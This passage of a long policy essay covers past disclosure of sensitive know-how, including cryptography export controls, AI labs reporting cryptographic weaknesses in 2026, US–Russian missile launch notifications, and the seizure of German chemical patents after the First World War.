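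They never did, because the government changed the rules. It had moved most commercial encryption off the weapons list at the end of 1996, and in January 2000 it allowed companies to export retail products with keys of any length after a single technical review. Programmers could post public source code online if they notified the government. Bernstein's lawsuit therefore did not force the disclosure through a final appeal, but it made the old rules riskier to keep. American software companies had also complained for years that they were losing customers to foreign competitors.

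### How far strong encryption spread

Those competitors existed. In June 1999, before the export rules changed, researchers led by Lance Hoffman of George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. At least 167 of them used strong ciphers. In 2016 the cryptographer Bruce Schneier and two colleagues found 865 products worldwide, 546 of them from outside the United States. Germany had the most foreign products, followed by Britain and Canada. The two teams searched in different ways and neither could find everything, so the drop from 805 to 546 does not mean that foreign encryption products became scarcer.

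The 1999 count is strong evidence that export controls had failed to keep the technology inside the United States. It is weaker evidence of how many adversaries hid their messages successfully. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreign governments encrypted less of their traffic than the NSA had expected: "You had a supply but no demand for it." Hellman added that people who did use good encryption often chose bad keys or made other mistakes.

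Internal records support this, at least for the early years. A panel that studied one of the NSA's codebreaking groups in 1979 found the group at an all-time peak, but warned that public cryptography was already producing technology once available only to specialists. Many governments also kept buying machines from Crypto AG, a Swiss company that the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned from 1970 and whose products they had rigged. The buyers could have read the open literature, but most apparently trusted a reputable supplier instead. Strong encryption reached ordinary people on a large scale only when companies built it into their products. WhatsApp switched it on for about a billion users in 2016, forty years after Diffie and Hellman's paper.

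### Gains for defenders and lost sight of rivals

Publication gave banks, companies, dissidents, criminals and foreign armies protection that governments had not planned to give them. The intelligence agencies' losses varied by target. The Soviet Union had skilled cryptographers of its own and did not need Stanford's research to protect its most important messages. The NSA's internal debate focused on the Third World, where better ciphers could end its access to traffic it could still read. Publication therefore probably changed the superpower rivalry less than it changed relations between strong and weak states.

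Losing intelligence about a rival can be dangerous even when the rival is only protecting itself. Intercepted messages may give warning of an attack, but they can also reveal that troop movements are an exercise. Without them, a government in a crisis has to rely more on guesswork. Encryption can also hinder arms control. When Soviet engineers encrypted the radio signals from missile tests, American analysts lost data they used to judge the missiles' size and performance. The SALT II treaty of 1979 banned such encryption where it would impede verification. The Soviets used their own ciphers for this, so academic publication was not the cause, and no crisis is known to have grown worse because an adversary adopted a published cipher. If such cases exist, they are probably still classified.

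### Open methods and the nuclear test ban

Cryptography also helped with a long-standing problem in arms control. The United States wanted to put seismometers on Soviet soil to check that the Soviet Union was not testing nuclear weapons underground. The Americans would need to know that nobody had altered the readings in transit, and the Soviets would want to be sure that the instruments sent nothing else.

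With conventional encryption, the two requirements conflicted. If the Americans kept the key secret, the Soviets could not read what was leaving their country. If the Americans shared it, the Soviets could read the messages but also forge them. Gustavus Simmons and his colleagues at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, saw that public-key methods solved this. A tamper-resistant instrument would sign its readings with a private key. The host country could check every message with the public key but could not forge one.

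Simmons also found that some signature schemes leave room for a hidden message inside the signature itself. In a system for counting missiles without revealing which silos held them, a few hidden bits could have given away the locations. He published the problem, which he called the subliminal channel, and governments could then choose designs that made it harder to exploit. This slightly eased the *transparency–security trade-off*, because the inspected state could reveal the agreed data and check that it revealed little more.

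Stations in the monitoring network for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, now sign their data digitally. Secret methods would have worked poorly, because neither side would trust an instrument that only the other understood. However, better signatures could not create the political will to ratify the treaty. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and it has never entered into force.

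### Why publication suited ciphers

A published cipher can still protect its user, because knowing how a good cipher works isn't enough to read the messages. The Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy captures everything except the key. Keys are easy to change, while replacing a compromised machine in every embassy is slow and expensive. Plutonium separation is different because a chemist who reads how to do it gains the means to make a weapon.

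Publication also makes ciphers stronger, because designers are poor judges of their own work. The government kept the cipher inside the Clipper chip secret, but in 1994 Matt Blaze of Bell Laboratories found a way to use the chip that prevented officials from recovering the key, which defeated the chip's purpose. To replace the Data Encryption Standard, the government held an open competition. Teams from around the world submitted 15 designs and spent years attacking one another's. Two Belgians designed the winner, which was announced in 2000, and the NSA later approved it for American top-secret information.

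The agency's case for secrecy was reasonable. Its cryptographic equipment could stay in use for decades, and Wallerstein explains that research published in the meantime might leave older machines vulnerable. But Inman eventually decided that he had given too much weight to eavesdropping. After thieves stole parts of the designs for the F-35 fighter, he said that if he had the choice again, he would ask how quickly researchers could make encryption available to protect companies as well as the government. His change of mind is significant because he had proposed the secrecy law, though he spoke with hindsight, more than thirty years after leaving the agency.

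Hellman's view also changed. He thought he had been mostly right but had acted for the wrong reasons, because he had let his ego persuade him that he would never have more impact on society. He said it could have been "something as bad as inventing nuclear weapons".

### AI and the disclosure of attacks

The argument for publishing a cipher does not extend easily to publishing a way to break one. Users of a broken cipher need time to replace it, and until they do, the disclosure helps anyone trying to read their messages. Replacing the cipher also does not protect messages that an adversary has already copied.

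Public-key systems face this danger because they depend on mathematical problems that nobody has proved to be hard. In September, Pimpale (2026) warned in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that AI might solve them. Within three months, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported these to the US government. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the findings did not affect the government's *post-quantum* standards, newer methods that rely on different mathematics and should withstand quantum computers.

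Private discussions with the government had been going on since the summer. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that at least three companies, Google being the third, had told officials that they were progressing unexpectedly fast. The companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. Officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

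On 2 December the NSA (2026) told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. It disclosed that AI companies had found problems in some systems in use, and warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to read later. In their statement three days later, the companies promised to move their own systems by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned, and to add safeguards against customers using their models to develop attacks. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

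This separates safety disclosure from know-how disclosure about as cleanly as possible. Users learn that they should switch and what to switch to, but not how to carry out the attack. Even so, rival laboratories learn from the warning that there is something to find. The warning also caused an immediate, sharp fall in the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography.

Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report of 7 December, cites two unnamed sources who said the agency was considering security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work at AI companies and a right to see significant code-breaking results first. The same sources said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research, Anthropic since October. The companies' joint statement did not mention a pause. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become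 formal requirements. Clearances would be the strictest American limit on cryptography since the 1990s. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide who sees such work and when.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, supports holding back discoveries that threaten systems in use while their owners repair them (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She objects to slowing the research itself, because people come to trust ciphers that survive attacks and nobody can assume that mathematics will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She has a commercial interest as a co-founder of a company that sells encryption products, but the history of the Data Encryption Standard and its successor supports her point about testing.

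Her argument is strongest for the new ciphers. On 30 November Anthropic published AI-assisted results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind some leading post-quantum methods. One was a quantum attack that, according to Goldwasser, would need computing resources of "astronomical proportions" to threaten systems in use today, so publishing it put nobody at risk. If researchers stop looking for such attacks, governments and companies will be hurrying to adopt less thoroughly tested ciphers.

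The risk of theft is the best reason for a pause. Careful disclosure offers little protection if spies can copy the results from a company's computers before anyone has repaired the affected systems, while a pause leaves them no new results to steal. But a pause helps only if rivals are not about to make the same discovery. One of Reuters' sources said that the halt had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Those estimates concern general ability, so they are only a rough guide to code-breaking, but if the gap there is similar, a long pause could use up most of American defenders' lead.

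In *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, Geller (2026) reports similar objections from industry and independent experts. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and that foreign companies would do the work that Americans could not.

The NSA can reach the main AI developers more easily than it could reach cryptographers in 1977, because the most capable models belong to a few American companies, whereas Hellman's colleagues were scattered across universities and needed no expensive equipment. But the voluntary review of the 1980s covered only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year. AI can produce results much faster, and the agency has no comparable influence over foreign laboratories or people who run open-weight models on their own computers.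 If the NSA had a right to see discoveries first, it would also have a reason to delay telling everyone else, because it breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones.

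## Shared missile-warning data and other exchanges meant to prevent accidental war

From 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other about some missile launches and nuclear accidents. Later, Washington and Moscow planned to share what their warning satellites and radars detected. All of this was activity disclosure, and it gave away almost no know-how. It was meant to reduce crisis instability, because an officer with a few minutes to judge an alarm might mistake a harmless rocket for the start of a war.

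### How warning systems detect a launch

A long-range missile burns its engines for about three to five minutes, and satellites can detect the intense infrared light from its exhaust within about a minute of launch. Ground radars provide a separate check by bouncing radio waves off the missile or its warheads, which lets operators calculate where the warheads will land. But a radar cannot detect a missile until the missile rises above the horizon. A missile from an American silo takes about half an hour to reach Russia, and Russian radar operators might have only fifteen minutes' notice. A missile from a submarine in the Norwegian Sea could arrive ten to fifteen minutes after launch.

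Warning sensors can detect something real and mistake it for an attack. In October 1960 a new American radar in Greenland picked up the rising moon, and its computers treated the echoes as a missile attack. On 26 September 1983 Soviet satellites registered five missile launches from the United States, apparently because of sunlight reflecting off high clouds. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, partly because he did not expect a real attack to begin with only five missiles.

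The computers behind the sensors can also fail. In November 1979 a training scenario got into the live system at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, and its screens showed a massive Soviet strike. In June 1980 a faulty chip caused another false alarm. Both times, American officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles.

### The Norwegian rocket

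On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. The four-stage Black Brant XII was bigger than the rockets they had fired from there before and climbed to more than 1,400 kilometres. It looked at first to Russian radar crews like a missile from an American submarine. A single missile could not destroy Russia's nuclear forces, but by exploding high in the atmosphere it could disrupt radars and communications before a larger attack.

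The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) reports that he and his top commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate their "nuclear briefcases", the portable terminals used to authorise a launch. Meanwhile, the radar crews worked out that the rocket was heading away from Russia. It came down in the sea near Spitsbergen.

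The scientists had followed the usual procedure and told the Russian Foreign Ministry about the Norwegian launch in advance, but the notice never reached the Defence Ministry or the radar crews, for reasons that are still unknown. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think that a message to Russia's risk reduction centre, which is part of the Defence Ministry and handles launch notices from the United States, would have prevented the alarm. This is plausible, since Russia had received the notice and it only failed to reach the people who needed it.

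Their claim that the incident was perhaps one of the closest nuclear calls so far is more doubtful, because relations between Washington and Moscow were fairly good in January 1995 and there was only one rocket. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, adds that Russia's own satellites reassured its leaders that they were not under attack. The same radar track would have been much more frightening during a confrontation over Berlin or Cuba.

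### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a sensor detects 95 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one in 1,000 occasions when there is no attack. These figures are illustrative, because governments do not publish the real ones.

In calm times, an officer might put the chance of an attack on any given occasion at 1 in 100,000. Over 100,000 such occasions, the officer would expect one attack, which the sensor would probably catch, and about 100 false alarms. So when the alarm sounds, there is only about a 1 per cent chance that it is real.

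If a crisis raises the prior chance of attack to 1 in 100, then 10,000 occasions would include 100 attacks, and the sensor would detect 95 of them. It would also give about ten false alarms. An alarm would therefore be about 91 per cent likely to be real, although the sensor is as reliable as before.

Independent data can bring the estimated chance of an attack down again. Suppose a second system shows nothing, and this result is 100 times more likely if there is no attack than if there is one. The odds of an attack were about 9.6 to 1, and dividing them by 100 gives about 0.096 to 1. The chance of an attack falls from 91 per cent to about 9 per cent, which is still alarming but gives an officer much more reason to wait.

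The second system must be independent of the first, since two sensors that the same cloud can fool are little better than one. If the data come from the rival, they must also be genuine, because an attacker who could falsify them would make them show no missiles. A receiver who is certain of this expects a clear screen whether or not missiles are on their way, so seeing one leaves the chance of attack at 91 per cent.

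Even moderate suspicion makes shared warning data much less reassuring. If the receiver thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that an attacker would falsify the data successfully, a clear screen lowers the probability of attack only to about 51 per cent. Years of accurate data may not help much, because a government planning a surprise attack would also send accurate data until the day it attacked.

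A launch notice sent a day ahead instead explains an alarm before it occurs. The notice is easier to believe if the missile then appears at the announced time and follows the announced path. A country could still disguise an attack as a test, but a single missile on a known path would be a poor first strike.

### The 1971 and 1988 agreements

The first arrangement came out of arms talks between the superpowers. The two governments had shared a hotline since 1963, but had no rules about when to use it. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* gives the text of the agreement they signed on 30 September 1971. Each government promised to tell the other immediately about any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and to make every effort to disarm or destroy the weapon harmlessly. Each also promised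 to report unidentified objects detected by its missile-warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if these could create a risk of nuclear war.

These promises left much to each government's judgement. After the press reported the NORAD alarm of 1979, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter to complain about the danger. The agreement had not clearly required Washington to tell him, because the alarm came from a training scenario rather than an unidentified object and involved no weapon. The alarm showed Moscow how easily American computers could go wrong, which a military command would rather keep secret.

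The rule on missile tests was also narrow, requiring advance notice only of launches that would go beyond a country's own territory toward the other country. Most Soviet tests of land-based missiles ended on the Kamchatka peninsula, inside the Soviet Union, so the rule did not cover them.

An agreement signed in Moscow on 31 May 1988 closed this gap. It covers every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. According to the Federation of American Scientists, each side must give at least 24 hours' notice of the planned date, launch area and impact area. For a launch from a submarine, the sender need only name a sea or a quarter of an ocean, so the rival can recognise the missile but cannot use the notice to find the submarine. This addresses the problem that made governments refuse inspections, because the notice gives only as much detail as its purpose requires.

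In his statement on the signing (Reagan Library, 1988), President Reagan said that both sides had already written similar rules into the draft of START, a much larger treaty on reducing nuclear arms. Washington proposed taking them out and agreeing on them separately. A separate agreement brought the launch notices into effect sooner, since START was not ready until 1991, and meant that they did not depend on the survival of START or the treaties that followed it.

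The United States and Russia send each other notices through two Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in the State Department and the other in the Russian Defence Ministry. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create the centres in September 1987. Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner wanted them to help manage crises and discuss nuclear doctrine, but Soviet negotiators insisted on a narrower role. In practice the centres exchange many standard messages, including more than 25,000 under the New START treaty of 2010. Staff test the line every two hours.

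Routine exchanges can make an unusual message easier to send. After the attacks on 11 September 2001, the United States put its forces on higher alert. The Pentagon's direct link to the Russian military was down, so the deputy secretary of state, Richard Armitage, used the risk reduction centre to tell Moscow that the alert was "not directed at Russia".

A harder test came in November 2024, when Russia attacked the Ukrainian city of Dnipro with the Oreshnik, a new ballistic missile that can carry nuclear warheads. Moscow warned Washington through the same channel about thirty minutes before the launch. The 1988 agreement, which requires at least a day's notice, did not apply because the missile's range was too short. Still, the warning meant that American officers did not have to guess what Russia was launching from a test range during a war. The notice did not protect the people of Dnipro,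 and the Russian government had an interest in frightening Ukraine's allies without provoking the United States.

The number of wars or near-wars the notices have prevented is harder to establish, and may be zero. Gottemoeller and Zhukov acknowledge that there is little public evidence that the centres are the reason accidental escalation has not occurred. They still judge the centres effective, mainly by contrasting the 2001 message with the Norwegian rocket. Rose Gottemoeller was the chief American negotiator of New START and worked with these arrangements for years, so she knows them well but is not a neutral judge. The case for the notices rests more on their low cost than on a record of averted disasters.

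The notices also depend on reciprocity. For years Russia sent voluntary notices to a wider group of countries, but it stopped in 2008, complaining that the United States and others were not doing the same. The Moscow Times' *US Agrees to Announce Missile Launches* reports that the United States agreed in 2010 to announce its civil and commercial space launches and most tests of long-range missiles, and that diplomats expected Russia to resume its notices.

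### The joint centre for the year 2000

A software problem led governments to try sharing the missile-warning data itself. Many old programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so computers might read 2000 as 1900 and crash or display false information. A blank screen might look like enemy sabotage.

American and Russian officers worked together at a temporary Center for Year 2000 Strategic Stability in Colorado Springs from late December 1999 to mid-January 2000. They watched data from American warning sensors, and the Russians had direct lines to Moscow. If either country's system had shown an attack, the officers could have checked the warning against the American data and telephoned an explanation.

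No false alarm occurred. On 31 December officers at the centre observed three short-range missiles that Russian forces had fired at Chechnya, and could see that they threatened neither country. The most serious American computer failure of the night affected a ground station for spy satellites but did not affect missile warning.

The experiment showed that officers from both countries could share a room and the same data, but it could not show whether Moscow would have believed the Americans in a real emergency. Both governments wanted the date change to pass quietly, and the centre closed within weeks.

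### The Joint Data Exchange Center

In September 1998, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin announced that they would share warning data permanently. Clinton and Vladimir Putin, Yeltsin's successor, signed the agreement in Moscow on 4 June 2000. The FAS's *Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC)* describes a centre in Moscow that would receive advance notices of launches and data from both countries' warning systems. The centre would open in phases, and by the end of the third phase it would also cover other countries' launches.

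Each side would report when and where a missile was launched, its general class and direction, and where and when its payload was likely to land. Neither would share raw signals from its satellites and radars, because a rival could use them to learn the equipment's sensitivity and blind spots. *Russia Warning* (Randle, 2000), a Voice of America report, describes a room with two screens, one showing selected American data and the other Russian data. Officers from both countries would keep watch around the clock. The Pentagon expected to need about a year to equip the building, a former kindergarten near Moscow, and another three months to train the staff.

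The filtering protected secrets but made the data harder to check. Russian officers would see the results of American computer analysis but not the evidence behind them. They could check reports of routine launches against their own radar data, but they would most need the American data when their own system had failed or shown something different.

The centre never opened. The first disputes were about taxes and liability. American officials wanted Russia to exempt the equipment from taxes and to protect Americans from lawsuits if something went wrong during the work. Russia resisted terms that would leave it to pay for damage Americans caused. Similar disputes over liability delayed other joint projects, including one to dispose of weapons plutonium.

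Relations between the United States and Russia worsened before lawyers could settle the dispute. In December 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave the treaty that limited missile defences. Russia feared that such defences could one day weaken its ability to retaliate, and it also objected to later American plans to put interceptors in Poland. Russia's war with Georgia in 2008 damaged relations further. Presidents Obama and Medvedev promised in 2009 to revive the centre, but relations worsened again and it was not revived.

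Taxes and liability alone are a weak explanation. The sums were small compared with the cost of either country's nuclear forces, and two governments that urgently wanted the centre could probably have settled these issues in the first year. Both valued the centre, but not enough to compromise before political conditions worsened.

Critics thought the centre was the wrong remedy. The Cato Institute called it "inherently ineffective" because Russia might not believe American data, and wanted the United States to help Russia restore its own warning satellites. In Randle's report, Jack Mendelsohn, a former American diplomat, estimates that Russia's warning satellites watched the United States for only a third to a half of each day. Only four of more than a dozen were left, and the breakup of the Soviet Union had put some radars outside Russia's borders.

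Past false alerts support the critics. The institute counts four in the two decades before its study, two American and two Russian. In three of them, a country's own satellites helped to show that no attack was under way. Soviet satellites caused the fourth, Petrov's 1983 alarm. Neither side resolved any of the four by looking at the other's data, though no shared centre existed at the time. New satellites can also give false warnings, as the Soviet ones did in 1983, so Russia needed radars as well.

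Helping a rival build warning satellites is harder than sharing warning data with it. It requires money and perhaps technology, and it gives the rival better information in war as well as in peace. The United States and Russia planned a pair of experimental satellites under a programme named RAMOS, but the United States cancelled it in 2004. Russia's old warning satellites had stopped working by early 2015, and it launched the first of a new generation that November. For most of that year, when relations with the West were very bad, Russia had only radars to warn it of an attack.

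The shared centre might still have been useful for launches by third countries. If Norway or North Korea fired a rocket, Washington would want Moscow to know the truth, and Russian officers would have less reason to suspect a trick. The centre would have been least useful if Russia suspected an American attack during a crisis, which was the case that mattered most.

Stephen Schwartz, then publisher of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, objected that better warning would cover up the real problem, which was that both countries could launch within minutes. He wanted them to change procedures so that a launch would take hours, giving officers time to resolve almost any false alarm without trusting the rival's data. But each government would need to be confident that the other had made the same change, and a race to restore readiness during a crisis could be dangerous.

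Later hopes for sharing data were more modest. In the National Academies' *Additional Future Possibilities for Cooperation*, joint committees of American and Russian experts considered a radar that would send data to both countries. They saw technical merit in it but concluded that it required much more trust than existed, and suggested that non-governmental groups study the idea in the meantime.

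### Coded locks as shared safety

An accidental war could also begin if someone fired a weapon without permission. The United States reduced this danger with *permissive action links*, locks that keep a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. In 1960 members of Congress toured NATO bases in Europe and found American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft, with little more than a single American sentry to prevent their use. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the American weapons in Europe.

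American officials then talked about the locks in public. At a conference in Ann Arbor that December, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described what they did and why they mattered, hoping the Soviet Union would copy them.

McNaughton could safely disclose the idea of the lock, much as a cipher can be published, because knowing that a lock exists does not help anyone open it. The detailed designs stayed classified because the design of a lock built deep into a warhead reveals something about the warhead.

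The Soviet Union adopted its own locks, but it is unclear how much the American example mattered. Soviet leaders might have fitted locks anyway, because they had strong reasons to worry about disobedient officers and had long kept many warheads in the custody of separate units. Even a small effect on Soviet practice would have justified the disclosure, since the United States gave up very little by making it.

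A more detailed transfer to Pakistan proved difficult. After the attacks of September 2001, American officials considered sharing lock technology to keep Pakistani weapons out of the hands of extremists. Government lawyers worried that this would break the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids the nuclear powers from helping other countries make nuclear weapons. Pakistani officials suspected that American locks might contain a hidden switch for disabling their arsenal, much as recipients of warning data had to consider whether the supplier had tampered with it. The United States helped with guarding and training instead, and Pakistan said it had developed its own locks.

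### The missile India fired by accident

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile, which crashed near the town of Mian Channu, about 124 kilometres inside Pakistan. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. Pakistan's air force had tracked it, and Pakistani officials announced the intrusion the next day. The Indian government did not publicly admit the accident until 11 March, when it blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance. It later dismissed three air force officers for failing to follow procedures.

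India and Pakistan had a hotline between their military operations chiefs, a 2005 agreement requiring notice of ballistic missile tests, and a 2007 agreement on accidents involving nuclear weapons. But the BrahMos is not a ballistic missile, its launch was not a planned test, and it carried no nuclear warhead, so no agreement clearly required India to report the launch. Pakistan complained that India had not used the hotline.

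The missile spent less than four minutes in Pakistani airspace, so even an immediate call could hardly have arrived before it landed. A call could have helped afterwards, while Pakistani commanders were judging whether more missiles would follow. Pakistan's restraint probably owed more to the circumstances, since there was no crisis at the time and a single missile had fallen in a place of no military importance. If the same accident had happened during the fighting between the two countries in May 2025, Pakistan would have had far more reason to suspect an attack, and two days of silence would have been much more dangerous.

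Part of the delay would remain even with a better hotline, because officials must first find out what happened and then admit to a rival that their forces lost control of a weapon. Embarrassment makes them reluctant to report "immediately," even when they are obliged to, and the same would be true in any US–China channel for AI incidents.

### Which arrangements still operate in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. That day, the *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* (2026) declared that the treaty no longer bound either country. Russia had suspended its participation in 2023, which ended the regular exchange of data on individual missiles and bombers. Launch notices have survived because they rest on the separate 1988 agreement.

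| Arrangement | Participants | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 launch notification agreement | United States and Russia | Operating |
| Hague Code of Conduct | 145 countries, but not China | Operating, with no fixed deadline for notices |
| Russia–China launch notification | Russia and China | Operating |
| India–Pakistan launch notification | India and Pakistan | Operating |
| US–China launch notification | None | No standing agreement; China has sent occasional voluntary notices |
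| Notification among the five recognised nuclear powers | United States, Russia, China, Britain and France | An American proposal without consensus |

The best evidence that the Russian arrangement works came a month after New START expired. On 4 March the United States tested a Minuteman III missile from California. Asked whether Washington had given notice, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that the 1988 agreement "is working" (B92, *Moscow admits*, 2026). Russian officials have little reason to give Washington undeserved credit. In August the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026) also described both countries as fulfilling the agreement.

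The agreement's future is less certain. In Interfax's *Vacuum in arms control will appear from Feb 2026*, an interview from before New START expired, Ryabkov confirmed that Russia would keep this agreement and another on notice of major strategic exercises, but said that what happened next would also depend on American conduct. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), updated on 19 November, finds that Russian officials have repeated their commitment to launch notices and crisis communication.

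The larger gap in these exchanges is with China. On 6 July it test-fired a ballistic missile from a submarine into the South Pacific. Australia, Japan and New Zealand confirmed receiving notice, but *US says China gave only hours’ warning before Pacific submarine missile launch* (Frontado, 2026) reports that, according to the State Department, China informed Washington only hours ahead and left out important details. At a disarmament conference in Geneva the following month, an American official said that the countries China notified had received "only two hours' notice at best" (*US Criticizes China Over Nuclear Missile Test in Pacific Ocean*, 2026). A Chinese diplomat replied that his government had notified the United States and other countries and had acted responsibly.

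Both accounts could be largely true, because China had not agreed to any deadline for giving notice. It does not belong to the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary arrangement from 2002 under which members announce their launches. The code itself sets no deadline. In the *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026), published by Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, 41 governments, including the United States, called for at least 24 hours' notice that includes the general type of missile, the launch area and the direction. China's ambassador called the appeal political and argued that earlier voluntary notices did not oblige his government to send more.

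China already exchanges launch notices with Russia, so it does not object to them in principle. But it has fewer nuclear weapons than the United States and may see more value in keeping the US uncertain about Chinese submarines. A notice modelled on the 1988 agreement would reveal little about where the submarines are, but China would also be accepting a procedure designed by its rivals.

The need for launch notices is growing as more countries test missiles and as states and companies launch more rockets into space. Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) warns that someone could mistake one of these launches for part of a pre-emptive attack. Washington has proposed launch notification and crisis communication among all five recognised nuclear powers, but by May it had not won their agreement.

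On 19 November the presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), their statement set out no steps for doing so. But China's published remarks left out its usual demand that the two larger nuclear powers make deep cuts before it joins arms control talks.

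## Patents seized and industrial processes demanded after the world wars

The victors of both world wars wanted know-how from German industry, whereas the missile-warning agreements passed on almost none. Germany made 87 per cent of the world's synthetic dyes in 1913, according to Gannon (2021) in *La refondation de l'industrie chimique française de l'azote*. A dye factory could switch to making explosives or poison gas. The Allies seized German patents, demanded chemical secrets in the Treaty of Versailles, and sent investigators through German factories after 1945.

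### What a patent teaches

An inventor who takes out a patent publishes a description of the invention, and in return the government lets the inventor stop others from making, using or selling it for a limited time, which was 17 years in the United States in 1919. The description is supposed to let a skilled person reproduce the invention, but it usually omits much of what a factory needs, such as how pure the raw materials must be or what to do when a batch fails. Inventors often don't know these details yet when they apply, and they may also leave some out on purpose. The German chemical company BASF described the pressures, temperatures and apparatus of its ammonia process in detail but avoided specifying the catalyst, the substance that makes the reaction fast enough to be useful.

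Under a compulsory licence, the owner normally keeps the patent and collects a royalty. The licensee gains legal permission but no new information, because anyone could already read the patent.

### The Trading with the Enemy Act

Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act on 6 October 1917, six months after the United States entered the war. *Compulsory Licensing* (Moser and Voena 2012) describes how the law became harsher. At first, American firms could use enemy-owned patents if this helped the war effort. In March 1918, Congress allowed A. Mitchell Palmer, the official in charge of enemy property, to sell what he held. A week before the Armistice, Congress extended the law to confiscate all enemy-owned patents.

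From 1919 the Chemical Foundation, acting for the government, granted American firms non-exclusive licences to the chemical patents at low royalties. It collected nearly $700,000 in royalties. The German owners lost this income as well as their patents, so they were worse off than under an ordinary compulsory licence. Palmer wanted to stop Germany from using its exports to fight what he called "a war after the war", not to reassure it.

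American firms had trouble using what they had gained. Du Pont's first batches of indigo, a blue dye, came out green. The Winthrop Chemical Company acquired Bayer's patents and American machinery but could not work out how to make the 63 drugs it was supposed to sell. The American authorities had jailed or deported the German supervisors, and nobody left knew how to run the machines. In a 1923 court case, Louis Freedman, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia, tried to make a gout drug from a confiscated patent and failed.

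The recession of 1920 added to the problem of missing know-how. Du Pont cut its dye research staff from 565 to 217, and its chemists had to wash their own glassware.

### American invention after the licences

Moser and Voena tested whether the licences eventually helped American inventors. They collected 128,953 American chemical patents from 1875 to 1939 and sorted them into 7,248 narrow subclasses, 336 of which contained at least one licensed German patent. They used *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change in patenting in the licensed subclasses with the change in the others over the same years. Anything that helped all subclasses equally, such as better university teaching, cancels out.

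After 1918, American inventors received 0.151 more patents a year in each licensed subclass than the comparison predicts. The average subclass had 0.619 a year, so the increase is nearly 25 per cent, although the paper's summary gives 20 per cent. When Moser and Voena exclude subclasses created after the war, the increase is 16 per cent.

The increase first became statistically significant in 1927 and was largest in the 1930s. Patents took two or three years to be granted, so inventors began filing most of the extra applications six to nine years after firms had obtained their licences. This delay fits the story of the green indigo. Du Pont's own licences had about four times as much effect on its patenting as licences held by other firms. Every firm could read the same patents, so Du Pont probably learned mainly by making the products.

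The main weakness of the study is that American firms chose which patents to license, and may have picked fields that were about to grow anyway. But they often chose fields where they were weak. Before the war, Americans held 50 per cent of the patents in the licensed subclasses, compared with 85 per cent in all the subclasses where German patents were available. To address the selection problem, Moser and Voena also used the number of confiscated patents, which the firms did not choose, to predict the number of licences. This gave a larger effect, about 0.31 extra patents a year for each licence, compared with 0.07 to 0.12 in the simpler analysis. However, this method assumes that confiscated patents affected American invention only through the licences. German companies had presumably patented most in promising fields, where American invention might have grown regardless.

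The tariff of 1922 could also explain the increase in American patenting, because it gave dyes and other chemicals made from coal tar especially strong protection. French inventors, who could not get the American licences, did not patent more in the licensed subclasses. This suggests that these fields were not booming everywhere, but it does not rule out the tariff, which would have helped American firms and not French ones. More reassuringly, the licensed subclasses still do better when Moser and Voena allow each broad class of chemicals to follow its own path from year to year. The licences probably raised American invention, but over a decade or more and by an amount that is hard to estimate precisely.

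### Invention in Germany

Companies that oppose compulsory licences argue that inventors will do less research if governments can give their inventions away. Baten, Bianchi and Moser (2015), in *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?*, looked for this effect in 79,591 chemical patents issued in Germany. They count 4,706 German-owned patents that the American government seized, of which it licensed 1,246. Moser and Voena, whose dataset covers only 19 classes of chemicals, count 727 licensed patents.

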